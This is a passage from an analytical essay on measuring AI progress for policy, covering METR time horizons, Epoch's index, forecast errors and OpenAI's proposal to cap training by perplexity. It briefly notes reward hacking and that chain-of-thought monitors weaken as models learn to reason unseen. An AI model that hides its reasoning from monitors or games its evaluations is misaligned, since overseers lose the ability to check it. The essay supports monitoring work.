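A system that does well in tests may also fail in use. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

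Public attitudes can also hold a technology back. Kapoor and colleagues say that people resist driverless cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers, and they regard this resistance as an obstacle to progress. Some of it may come from people who, like Calo, want to know how much safer the cars are, and compared with whom.

The objection is stronger when adoption is slow. Suppose AI systems will gain some ability in one to three years, and hospitals will take another five to fifteen years to put it to use. The effects will then arrive in 6 to 18 years, a range of 12 years. If a measurement showed exactly when the systems would gain the ability, the range would narrow only to 10 years. A criminal who wants to break into computers might take six months at most to use a new ability. The effects would then arrive in 1 to 3.5 years, and the same measurement would narrow the range from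 two and a half years to six months.

So the best reply is that capability is the right quantity to watch wherever adoption is fast. Attackers adopt new systems quickly, and so do AI developers, who can use a new system in their own research as soon as they have built it.

Kapoor and colleagues partly accept this. They take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, and they want to measure progress towards it to get early warning. But they object that most existing tests use tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They want better measures of capability as well as measures of adoption.

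Slow institutions can also be a reason to watch capability more closely. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* argues that AI systems now advance far faster than the institutions that have to govern, absorb or understand them. Its example is a 2026 US government order for Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer. Kapoor and colleagues could cite the same episode in support of their view, because the order changed who could use the models without any change in the models' capability.

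### Whether publishing a trend speeds it up

Published measures may also encourage the race they track. Whittlestone and Clark cite Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a trend that helped policymakers plan ahead. Chip makers also planned by it. Each expected its rivals to keep pace and invested enough to do the same, which helped make the forecast come true.

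Some people who work on AI safety fear that METR's time-horizon chart has a similar effect. In January 2026, two investors at the venture capital firm Sequoia called the performance of long-horizon agents the one exponential curve to bet on, and cited METR's doubling time. If investors act on the chart and governments do not, publishing it increases investment in AI development without increasing caution. Critics add that competition over time horizons is dangerous because it rewards companies for building AI systems that work independently for long periods.

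Defenders of the chart, some of them at METR, reply that the leading companies already aimed to automate AI research and can run similar tests in private, so publication mainly informs everyone else, including policymakers. If the chart were driving investment, the defenders would expect companies to ask METR how to make their models more independent, or to set target horizons for the coming year, and they do not see this happening. METR also keeps many of its tasks private and does not publish a leaderboard.

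METR's original data begin in 2019, but it first published the trend in March 2025, so the defenders are right that publication cannot have caused the growth up to then. It is much harder to tell whether the chart has contributed to growth since, because investors have had many other reasons to put money into AI.

Even if the critics are right, their argument applies only to publicizing one kind of measure. A government can use results in its own planning without publishing all of them. Some measures would do good if companies competed on them. For example, a test of how easily people can monitor a model would give developers a reason to make their models easier to supervise, provided they could not raise the score by other means.

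### If the trend flattens

Advocates who justify safety policy by a rising trend may lose credibility if the trend stalls. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, warned of a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect. If progress paused, officials might conclude that the warnings had been false, and distrust both the policies and the people who proposed them. He thought progress could pause because AI failed to make enough money for investors or because the current technical approach reached its limits, but he expected either kind of pause to be temporary.

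Leicht argued that risks could grow during the pause. Computing power would keep getting cheaper, so progress could be very fast once somebody found a better method. By then, businesses would have built AI into more of their services, so a flawed new model would reach many users at once, whereas the early chatbots had reached mostly experimenters. Safeguards designed for the old systems might not work on the new ones.

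Progress has not paused since he wrote, but speech recognition shows that a pause can be misleading. Xiong and colleagues recall that error rates on Switchboard were stuck at around 15% in the mid-2000s, before neural networks brought them well below 10%. An official who decided in 2006 not to prepare for automatic transcription of telephone calls would have been proved wrong within about ten years.

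Leicht advised policymakers and their advisers to hedge their predictions, to say openly that progress might stall, and to give regulators the expertise, access and tools to follow the field during a lull. Advocates can also rely less on the trend by pointing to faults in systems that people already use. For example, a speech recogniser that gets half of a patient's words wrong needs fixing even if next year's models are no better.

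## Benchmark series and the forecasts drawn from them

Switchboard became much less useful once the best systems made few errors, and newer benchmarks have lost their usefulness faster. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, an exam with questions on subjects from history to genetics. The best language model scored 43.9% when the exam appeared in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores can hardly rise further.

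A forecaster needs a series of measurements that spans many generations of models. METR makes one by converting test results into human working time. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, makes another by combining many benchmarks into an index.

### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks but kept much the same method.

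1. Collect tasks. METR has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. A program can mark each one as a pass or a fail.
2. Time people on them. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, generally from the same instructions that the AI system gets. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate.
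3. Run the model. Each model attempts each task several times, and staff check the runs for reward hacking.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. Find the length at which the curve passes through 50%. That is the model's time horizon.
6. Do the same for successive models, plot their horizons against their release dates on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, and draw a straight line through the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

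The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve, an S-shape that statisticians often use for probabilities. For a task of length *t* it gives

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the *h* and *β* that best match the model's passes and fails. If *h* is four hours and *β* is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. If *β* is 0.5, the horizon is still four hours, but the model reaches 80% only on tasks of 15 minutes or less.

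The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, although many people take it for the time an AI system can work unsupervised. It also doesn't show how much a system's success varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

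### How Epoch combines many benchmarks

Epoch has the different problem of comparing models that may never have taken the same useful test, such as one from 2022 and one from 2025. It solves this with item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. METR's method belongs to the same family, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

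For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the researchers first gather the scores of many models on many benchmarks. They then assume that one number, *C*, describes how able each model is, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score 27%, a model at 140 should score 50%, and a model at 150 should score 73%. Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties and slopes in advance, so a computer searches for the values whose predicted scores best match all the recorded ones. Models that took both old and new tests link the older and newer parts of the series.

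The formula would work equally well if every ability and difficulty were 1,000 higher, so Epoch AI has to fix the scale by convention. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. GPT-3.5 then scores 118.6, and Gemini 3 Pro, which had the top score in late 2025, scores 154.0. Epoch doesn't tie the index to anything outside the tests, so it can use many more tests than METR can. But an official can learn from a score of 154 only that the model did better than one that scored 150.

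The two series can rank models differently. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 score 150.0 and 149.9 on Epoch's index, but METR gives Opus 4.5 a time horizon 50% longer than GPT-5's. That gap is within the margin of error, but an official comparing the two companies could still draw a different conclusion from each series.

### What the series show

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) shows that the seven-month doubling time changes with the years and tasks included. The table gives doubling times in days, with confidence intervals in brackets where METR published them.

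| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 197, using the original scores for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Growth has been faster in recent years on both sets of tasks. METR also cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mainly because it changed the tasks, which lowered its estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for the newest models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, summed up the new pace as tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

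Epoch found a similar change in April 2024, when the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster. METR's horizons sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the result by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checking their predictions against the later part. On three measures (the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics tests), the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and which developers train heavily by rewarding correct results, started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted the later data nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise rate.

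The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Epoch built it from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies had not focused their training on these conditions. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can automatically reward a model for correct ones. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check.

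METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) assessed abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

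These results support Kapoor and colleagues' view that performance on checkable and open-ended work has diverged. But a funder cannot tell from them how fast open-ended abilities are growing, because models that fail at a task today may be improving at it quickly or hardly at all. Estimating the rate requires at least two measurements taken some time apart.

### The error in a single score

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing a random sample of tasks and attempts from its own data and refitting the curve. Thomas Kwa, who helped devise the method at METR, wrote in January 2026 that he had no idea whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half.

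The enlarged set of tasks narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and about 12 hours. The interval widened again with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. METR put that model's horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee reports a range from 5 to 66 hours. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model usually fails, and it had few of those left. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

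The choice of statistical method also affects the estimates. Alexander Barry of METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made its record strictly better, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve has only two parameters, so it can fit occasional failures on very easy tasks only by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Removing those failures let the curve drop more steeply, which shortened the estimated horizon.

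Barry found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered the horizon estimates for recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspected that the drop only showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

The task lengths are uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the lengths of the other 26. Barry calculated that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too long, which tends to exaggerate the horizons of the best models. He thought correcting for this might shorten those horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any figure from zero to 60%.

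Better measurements of long tasks would be expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing four people on each of 30 such tasks would cost nearly $1 million, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

### From a score to a date

Forecasters nevertheless rely on METR's series. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The calculation is short. If the horizon is now *h* and doubles every *D* months, it reaches a target *H* after

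months = D × log₂(H/h)

The target here is 167 hours, which METR counts as a working month. Reaching it from 4 hours 49 minutes requires a 35-fold increase, or about 5.1 doublings. The table gives the waiting time from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, first using METR's central estimate and then using each end of its interval.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
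|---|---|---|
| 1 h 49 min | 46 months | 24 months |
| 4 h 49 min | 36 months | 18 months |
| 20 h 25 min | 21 months | 11 months |

On the central estimate, the month-long horizon arrives in late 2028 at the slower pace and in spring 2027 at the faster one. The top of the interval is 11 times the bottom, but at the faster pace that means an arrival between October 2026 and November 2027, which is a usable range for many plans.

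An error in the starting score has a limited effect on the forecast. If the true horizon is half the estimate, the forecast date is off by one doubling time, however distant the target. An error in the doubling time accumulates with every doubling, so it matters more for distant targets. The difference between the two doubling times moves the forecast date by about 17 months for a month-long horizon and by about 30 months for a working year of 2,000 hours.

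Kwa argues that whether GPT-2 had a horizon of half a second or three seconds hardly changes the slope, because the series covers such an enormous range. He considers the slope and the date it implies the most important results, and sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A minister who receives a briefing each time a company releases a model would do better to ask once or twice a year whether the doubling time has changed.

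The funder in the earlier example, choosing between a 24-month project and a stopgap, should prefer the stopgap if the doubling time is below about five and a half months. METR's figure since 2019 is above that threshold, but its interval for models since 2023, on the enlarged set of tasks, is entirely below it, at 3.5 to 5.3 months. The funder can therefore tolerate error in any one score, but she has to decide whether to base her forecast for the next two years on the past three years or on the whole series.

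The doubling time might not stay constant either. Some forecasters expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, because a system as capable as a person at everything could do tasks of any length. Kwa points out that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing a single assumption about how quickly the doublings speed up can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. Very little data exists to test that assumption.

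### What the series measure

Even an exactly measured horizon might be a poor guide to the capability an official cares about. Researchers call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

METR's horizon measures performance on self-contained, clearly specified technical tasks. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work, it found similar exponential growth but very different levels. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, partly because models were bad at seeing what was on the screen. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both horizons grow at the same rate, screen work will reach any given length 19 to 24 months after software work with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and 37 to 47 months after it with a doubling time of seven months. A labour ministry that used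 the software trend to forecast office work could be nearly four years too early.

In some fields, human time may be the wrong measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming task, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed, and Kwa writes that he still does not know why.

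Work inside a company also differs from a test. Employees know the history of a project, depend on colleagues and often have to work out what the task is. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons that others had estimated from Epoch's index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

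If the gap stayed constant at a factor of 33, it would only delay the forecast, by about 18 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If that continued, the benchmark's slope would also be misleading, and shifting the forecast by a fixed number of months would not correct it. However, five months is a short period for measuring a slope, and some of the requests that staff gave their AI systems may have been impossible, an objection Naam also discusses.

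#### Whether each doubling is the same size

METR assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take with a curve whose shape they estimated from the data. They repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families (groups of similar tasks), fitted the curve to the rest, and used it to predict the results on the omitted families. The curve predicted these results better than the strongest version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures.

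The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, meaning that within that range, tasks that took people longer were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same height on METR's chart.

The correction mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and makes little difference to the strongest ones. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they caution that the relation is not guaranteed to stay straight beyond the longest tasks in the data. A month-long project may be far harder for an AI system than a week-long one, or hardly any harder. The dates in the table above depend on how the relation behaves in that untested range.

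#### The missing unit

A more radical objection is that capability has no natural unit, so any statement about how fast it is growing depends on the choice of scale. Going from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added about seven hours to the horizon. That is more hours than all earlier progress combined, but it is 1.3 doublings, compared with about six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Both calculations are correct, and no experiment could show which scale measures real capability.

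Epoch's index has the same problem. Its intervals depend on the shape of the curve that Epoch assumes for every benchmark, and another plausible shape would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others. The index and METR's time horizon may also be closely related. Nguyen and Fithian calculated the kind of ability score Epoch uses for each model, rescaled it, and found that it matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly. The same progress can therefore look steady on a chart of the index and exponential on a chart of time horizons.

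Forecasts also depend on whether the trend is assumed to be straight on a linear or a logarithmic scale. The best horizon rose from about one hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours a year later. Adding another 11 hours gives a forecast of 23 hours for February 2027, while multiplying by 12 again gives 144. METR compared the two assumptions on models from 2019 to March 2025 and found that exponential growth fitted far better than linear growth.

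The objection weakens some claims more than others. "AI capability doubled last year" has no clear meaning, but people can check the prediction that "within two years, an AI system will complete half of these 40-hour programming tasks" whatever scale they prefer. The objection partly applies to Epoch's finding of acceleration. The finding depends on Epoch's units, but a forecaster who ignored the 2024 change would have predicted later scores on those tests less accurately.

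### The forecasting record

METR's 2025 paper extended the seven-month trend to forecast a month-long horizon in 2030. Newer models already allow us to partly check that forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025. On the seven-month trend, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of about 3 hours 20 minutes. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and the bottom of its interval, five hours, was also above the forecast. The trend would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, so the forecast was about 13 months too slow, or four months if the true horizon was only five hours.

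If the forecast is restarted from 12 hours, the horizon would reach a working month in spring 2028 even if it went back to doubling every seven months, and in spring 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months.

People who expected a sudden jump have also been wrong. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had found some arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling, and that if they had been right, models might already have had an eight-hour horizon. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of two to four hours, depending on the set of tasks. METR's central estimate first passed eight hours with Opus 4.6, six months later. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

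When Opus 4.5 still had the longest measured time horizon, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast what the longest would be at the end of 2026. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but Cotra set her median at 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. After Opus 4.6 appeared in February, she considered the forecast too low. The model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's data that she counted as longer than eight hours. She wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress.

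The original test could not show whether Cotra's forecast was right, because METR did not trust its measurements above 16 hours. Naam cites an estimate based on Epoch's index that put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. A model's 50% horizon is always longer than its 80% horizon, so if that estimate is right, the best models passed Cotra's median forecast at least four months early.

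*METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind reasoning models, and could no longer scale it up so quickly. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, though the forecast period runs through 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (interval 1.3 to 3 times).

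Longer-range forecasts have moved in the same direction as the short ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes two surveys of AI researchers a year apart. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should revise a date earlier about as often as later, so a long run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that people have been adjusting too slowly. It doesn't prove this, since the new dates could be as wrong as the old ones. Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes for anyone to judge how reliable its methods are.

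Among the few forecasts that can be checked, simply extending the long-run trend predicted progress months or about a year too late, and the boldest expectations for 2025 predicted it about half a year too early. Most of these forecasts concern one kind of work and overlapping sets of tasks, so they are close to a single test of the method. They do not test forecasts about judgment or the wider economy.

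### What errors in each direction cost

An agency that plans for slow progress will have its safeguards ready too late if progress is fast. If an agency had relied on the seven-month trend in early 2025 and aimed to finish preparing for a 12-hour horizon in March 2027, a model with that horizon would have arrived more than a year before the agency was ready, and the agency would have missed at least one annual budget in which it could have requested money.

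In the opposite case, the agency pays early for something it does not yet need. It may train staff on systems that are obsolete by the time the danger comes, or replace software that could have lasted another two years. Businesses complying with a premature rule would also bear costs, and officials who had warned of the danger would face the loss of trust Leicht described.

The agency can weigh the two errors against each other. Let *E* be the cost of each month that it is ready too early and *L* the cost of each month that it is too late. Postponing readiness by a month saves *E* if the capability has not yet arrived and costs *L* if it has. The agency should therefore choose the date at which the probability that the capability has already arrived is

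P = E / (E + L)

If a month's delay does nine times as much harm as a month of idle preparation, P is 10%, and the agency should aim for a date that it thinks has only a one-in-ten chance of being too late. For the month-long horizon, it would plan for the early end of the dates in the table, between late 2026 and spring 2027, even if it thought 2028 more likely. For a ban on some use of AI, a premature month might do three times as much harm as a late one. P is then 75%, and the government should wait until the capability has probably arrived. Two departments that agree on every probability can therefore both be right to act more than a year apart.

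Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts like the scenarios that defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely each one is. They also advise governments to name in advance the observations that would make them revise their plans, such as an AI system completing software projects of several weeks without human help.

Until November 2026, METR's longest tasks took people about 30 hours, so nobody could have used its chart to tell when a system had passed that point. METR has now added longer tasks, but a government planning to act on the results would want to know how long those tasks actually take people. Finding out would cost perhaps $1 million for 30 month-long tasks, which is small compared with the harm of preparing a year too late.

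## Company data on training loss and research speed, and the proposal to set limits by them

METR has to keep finding longer tasks because the best models soon pass most of the ones it has. AI developers have a measure that does not require new tasks as models improve. Before a company teaches a language model to answer questions or write software, it trains the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining, and the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen is its pretraining loss. Companies usually keep these figures secret, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published theirs. Their chief scientists disagreed about whether developers should use the figures to limit how fast AI advances.

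### What loss measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how researchers turn these probabilities into a score. They look up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the negative of its natural logarithm, and average the results over the whole text. For a text of *N* tokens, the loss is

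L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token number *i* after reading the tokens before it. Researchers call *L* the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is its exponential, e^L, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the loss, is 0.77. The perplexity is about 2.15, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero and a perplexity of one.

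Text that can be predicted well can also be stored in less space, by giving shorter codes to likelier tokens. At a loss of 0.77, each token takes about 1.1 bits on average. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), builds on this link in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to argue that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a better compressor.

Developers use loss to forecast a model's strength partly because they can forecast the loss itself. They train a series of small models and fit a curve such as

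L = E + k·C^(−α)

where *C* is the computing power used in training, *E* is the error that no model could remove, and *k* and *α* are constants. If *α* is 0.05, ten times as much computing power removes about 11% of the error above *E*. The developer can then read off the likely loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

The link between loss and ability is much less exact. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on remarks by OpenAI staff, quotes one of them saying that lower loss means greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". No formula links a loss of 0.8 to any particular skill. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most tokens are easy to predict, so a model could become much better at a rare and dangerous task with hardly any change in its loss.

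### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. It was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026, for METR) fits two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes the unreleased model. Under the scaling formula, if computing power grows by the same factor every year, each year's fall in loss should be a little smaller than the last. Something else must have changed to produce the acceleration, such as the training methods, the data,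 the growth of computing power or the way the figures were made.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss hardly changed in the early period, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. In those years OpenAI's models went from writing short passages of code to completing tasks that take people hours. Almost all of that improvement came from training after pretraining, so an official who watched only the loss would have thought that AI had stalled.

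The same post gives reasons to doubt the size of the acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of text is small. All the models were scored on the same sample, so its small size alone would not favour the newest ones, but its content might, since recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov found some evidence against this explanation in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He tested 19 models whose weights anyone can download on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts, all written after the models' training data ended. Scores on the three kinds of text were closely correlated. However, he could not test OpenAI's models, and nobody outside the company can check how it chose its sample.

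### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity as a shared measure of general intelligence and to use it to decide when to slow down. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal in full. Developers would agree on a first limit, expressed in perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. They would then agree on the next limit and milestone.

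His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and a monitor is a program that reads it for signs of misconduct. These monitors become less useful as models learn to reason without writing anything down. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) reports that OpenAI found this ability grew as pretraining loss fell, and that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had already become harder to monitor in some respects.

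Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants people to watch this range but did not propose it as the limit, and OpenAI staff said soon afterwards that the company had not made a specific proposal. Pachocki based the range on recent changes in what models could do in mathematics and computer security, which appeared once loss fell below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and solutions began to arrive one after another when loss reached about 0.76. He thinks a similar rush of results could come in AI research itself in about 2027.

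The two rates in OpenAI's record give very different dates for reaching that range.

| Starting point in November 2026 | Loss falls 0.156 a year | Loss falls 0.022 a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761 | 0.70 in about 5 months, 0.68 in about 6 | 0.70 in about 2.8 years, 0.68 in about 3.7 |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, at 0.732 | 0.70 in about 2.5 months, 0.68 in about 4 | 0.70 in about 1.5 years, 0.68 in about 2.4 |

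At the recent rate, OpenAI would have a model in the range early in 2027. Developers who wanted a limit just above it would have only weeks to agree on one. Inventing a better monitor might take much longer, and the limit would then hold up pretraining until the research was done. Pachocki intends this, and it would give safety researchers a definite result to deliver.

The weakest part of his case is the link between the numbers and the abilities. He says he does not know which abilities will appear at 0.68 to 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. OpenAI had its own loss figures when it published *AI progress and recommendations* in November 2025. It expected systems that could make "very small discoveries" in 2026, and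 was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Within a year its models were solving open problems in mathematics, and a mathematician at Anthropic had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Evidently, a company with the best data on loss can still be surprised by what its models do.

This uncertainty does not rule out the proposal. If developers could predict which abilities each fall in loss would bring, they could prepare for them and would have less need for a general limit. But it does mean nobody can say whether a limit of 0.70 is too high, too low or right.

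### Why loss per token misleads

A single limit on training loss would require companies to measure it on the same scale, but they divide text into tokens in different ways. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Each Anthropic token contains less information and is easier to predict, so Anthropic's models have a lower loss per token even if they predict the text no better.

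In an invented example, two models process the same 1,000 bytes of text, a byte being roughly one letter in English. Model A divides the text into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 per token. Model B divides it into 350 tokens and has a loss of 0.65 per token. Multiplying each loss by the model's number of tokens and dividing by the number of bytes gives a fair comparison.

- Model A: 250 × 0.90 / 1,000 = 0.225 per byte
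- Model B: 350 × 0.65 / 1,000 = 0.2275 per byte

Model A predicts the text slightly better. Yet a limit of 0.70 per token would stop B and let A through.

Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models from five families on a set of Wikipedia articles and found that differences in how the models split text into tokens could change perplexity by up to 21.6%. OpenAI's move from a loss of 0.761 to 0.70 would lower perplexity by only 6%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the size of the effect varies with the text, but a limit on loss per token would clearly be unfair. OpenAI's staff replied that the adjustment is easy, and they are right. But Davidmanheim complained that a company making a good-faith proposal should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

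The same fault could affect OpenAI's own record. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the newer method produces fewer tokens for the same text and OpenAI did not correct for this, the record understates the progress between those models. The old rate of 0.022 a year would then be too low, and the seven-fold acceleration too high.

### Kaplan's reply

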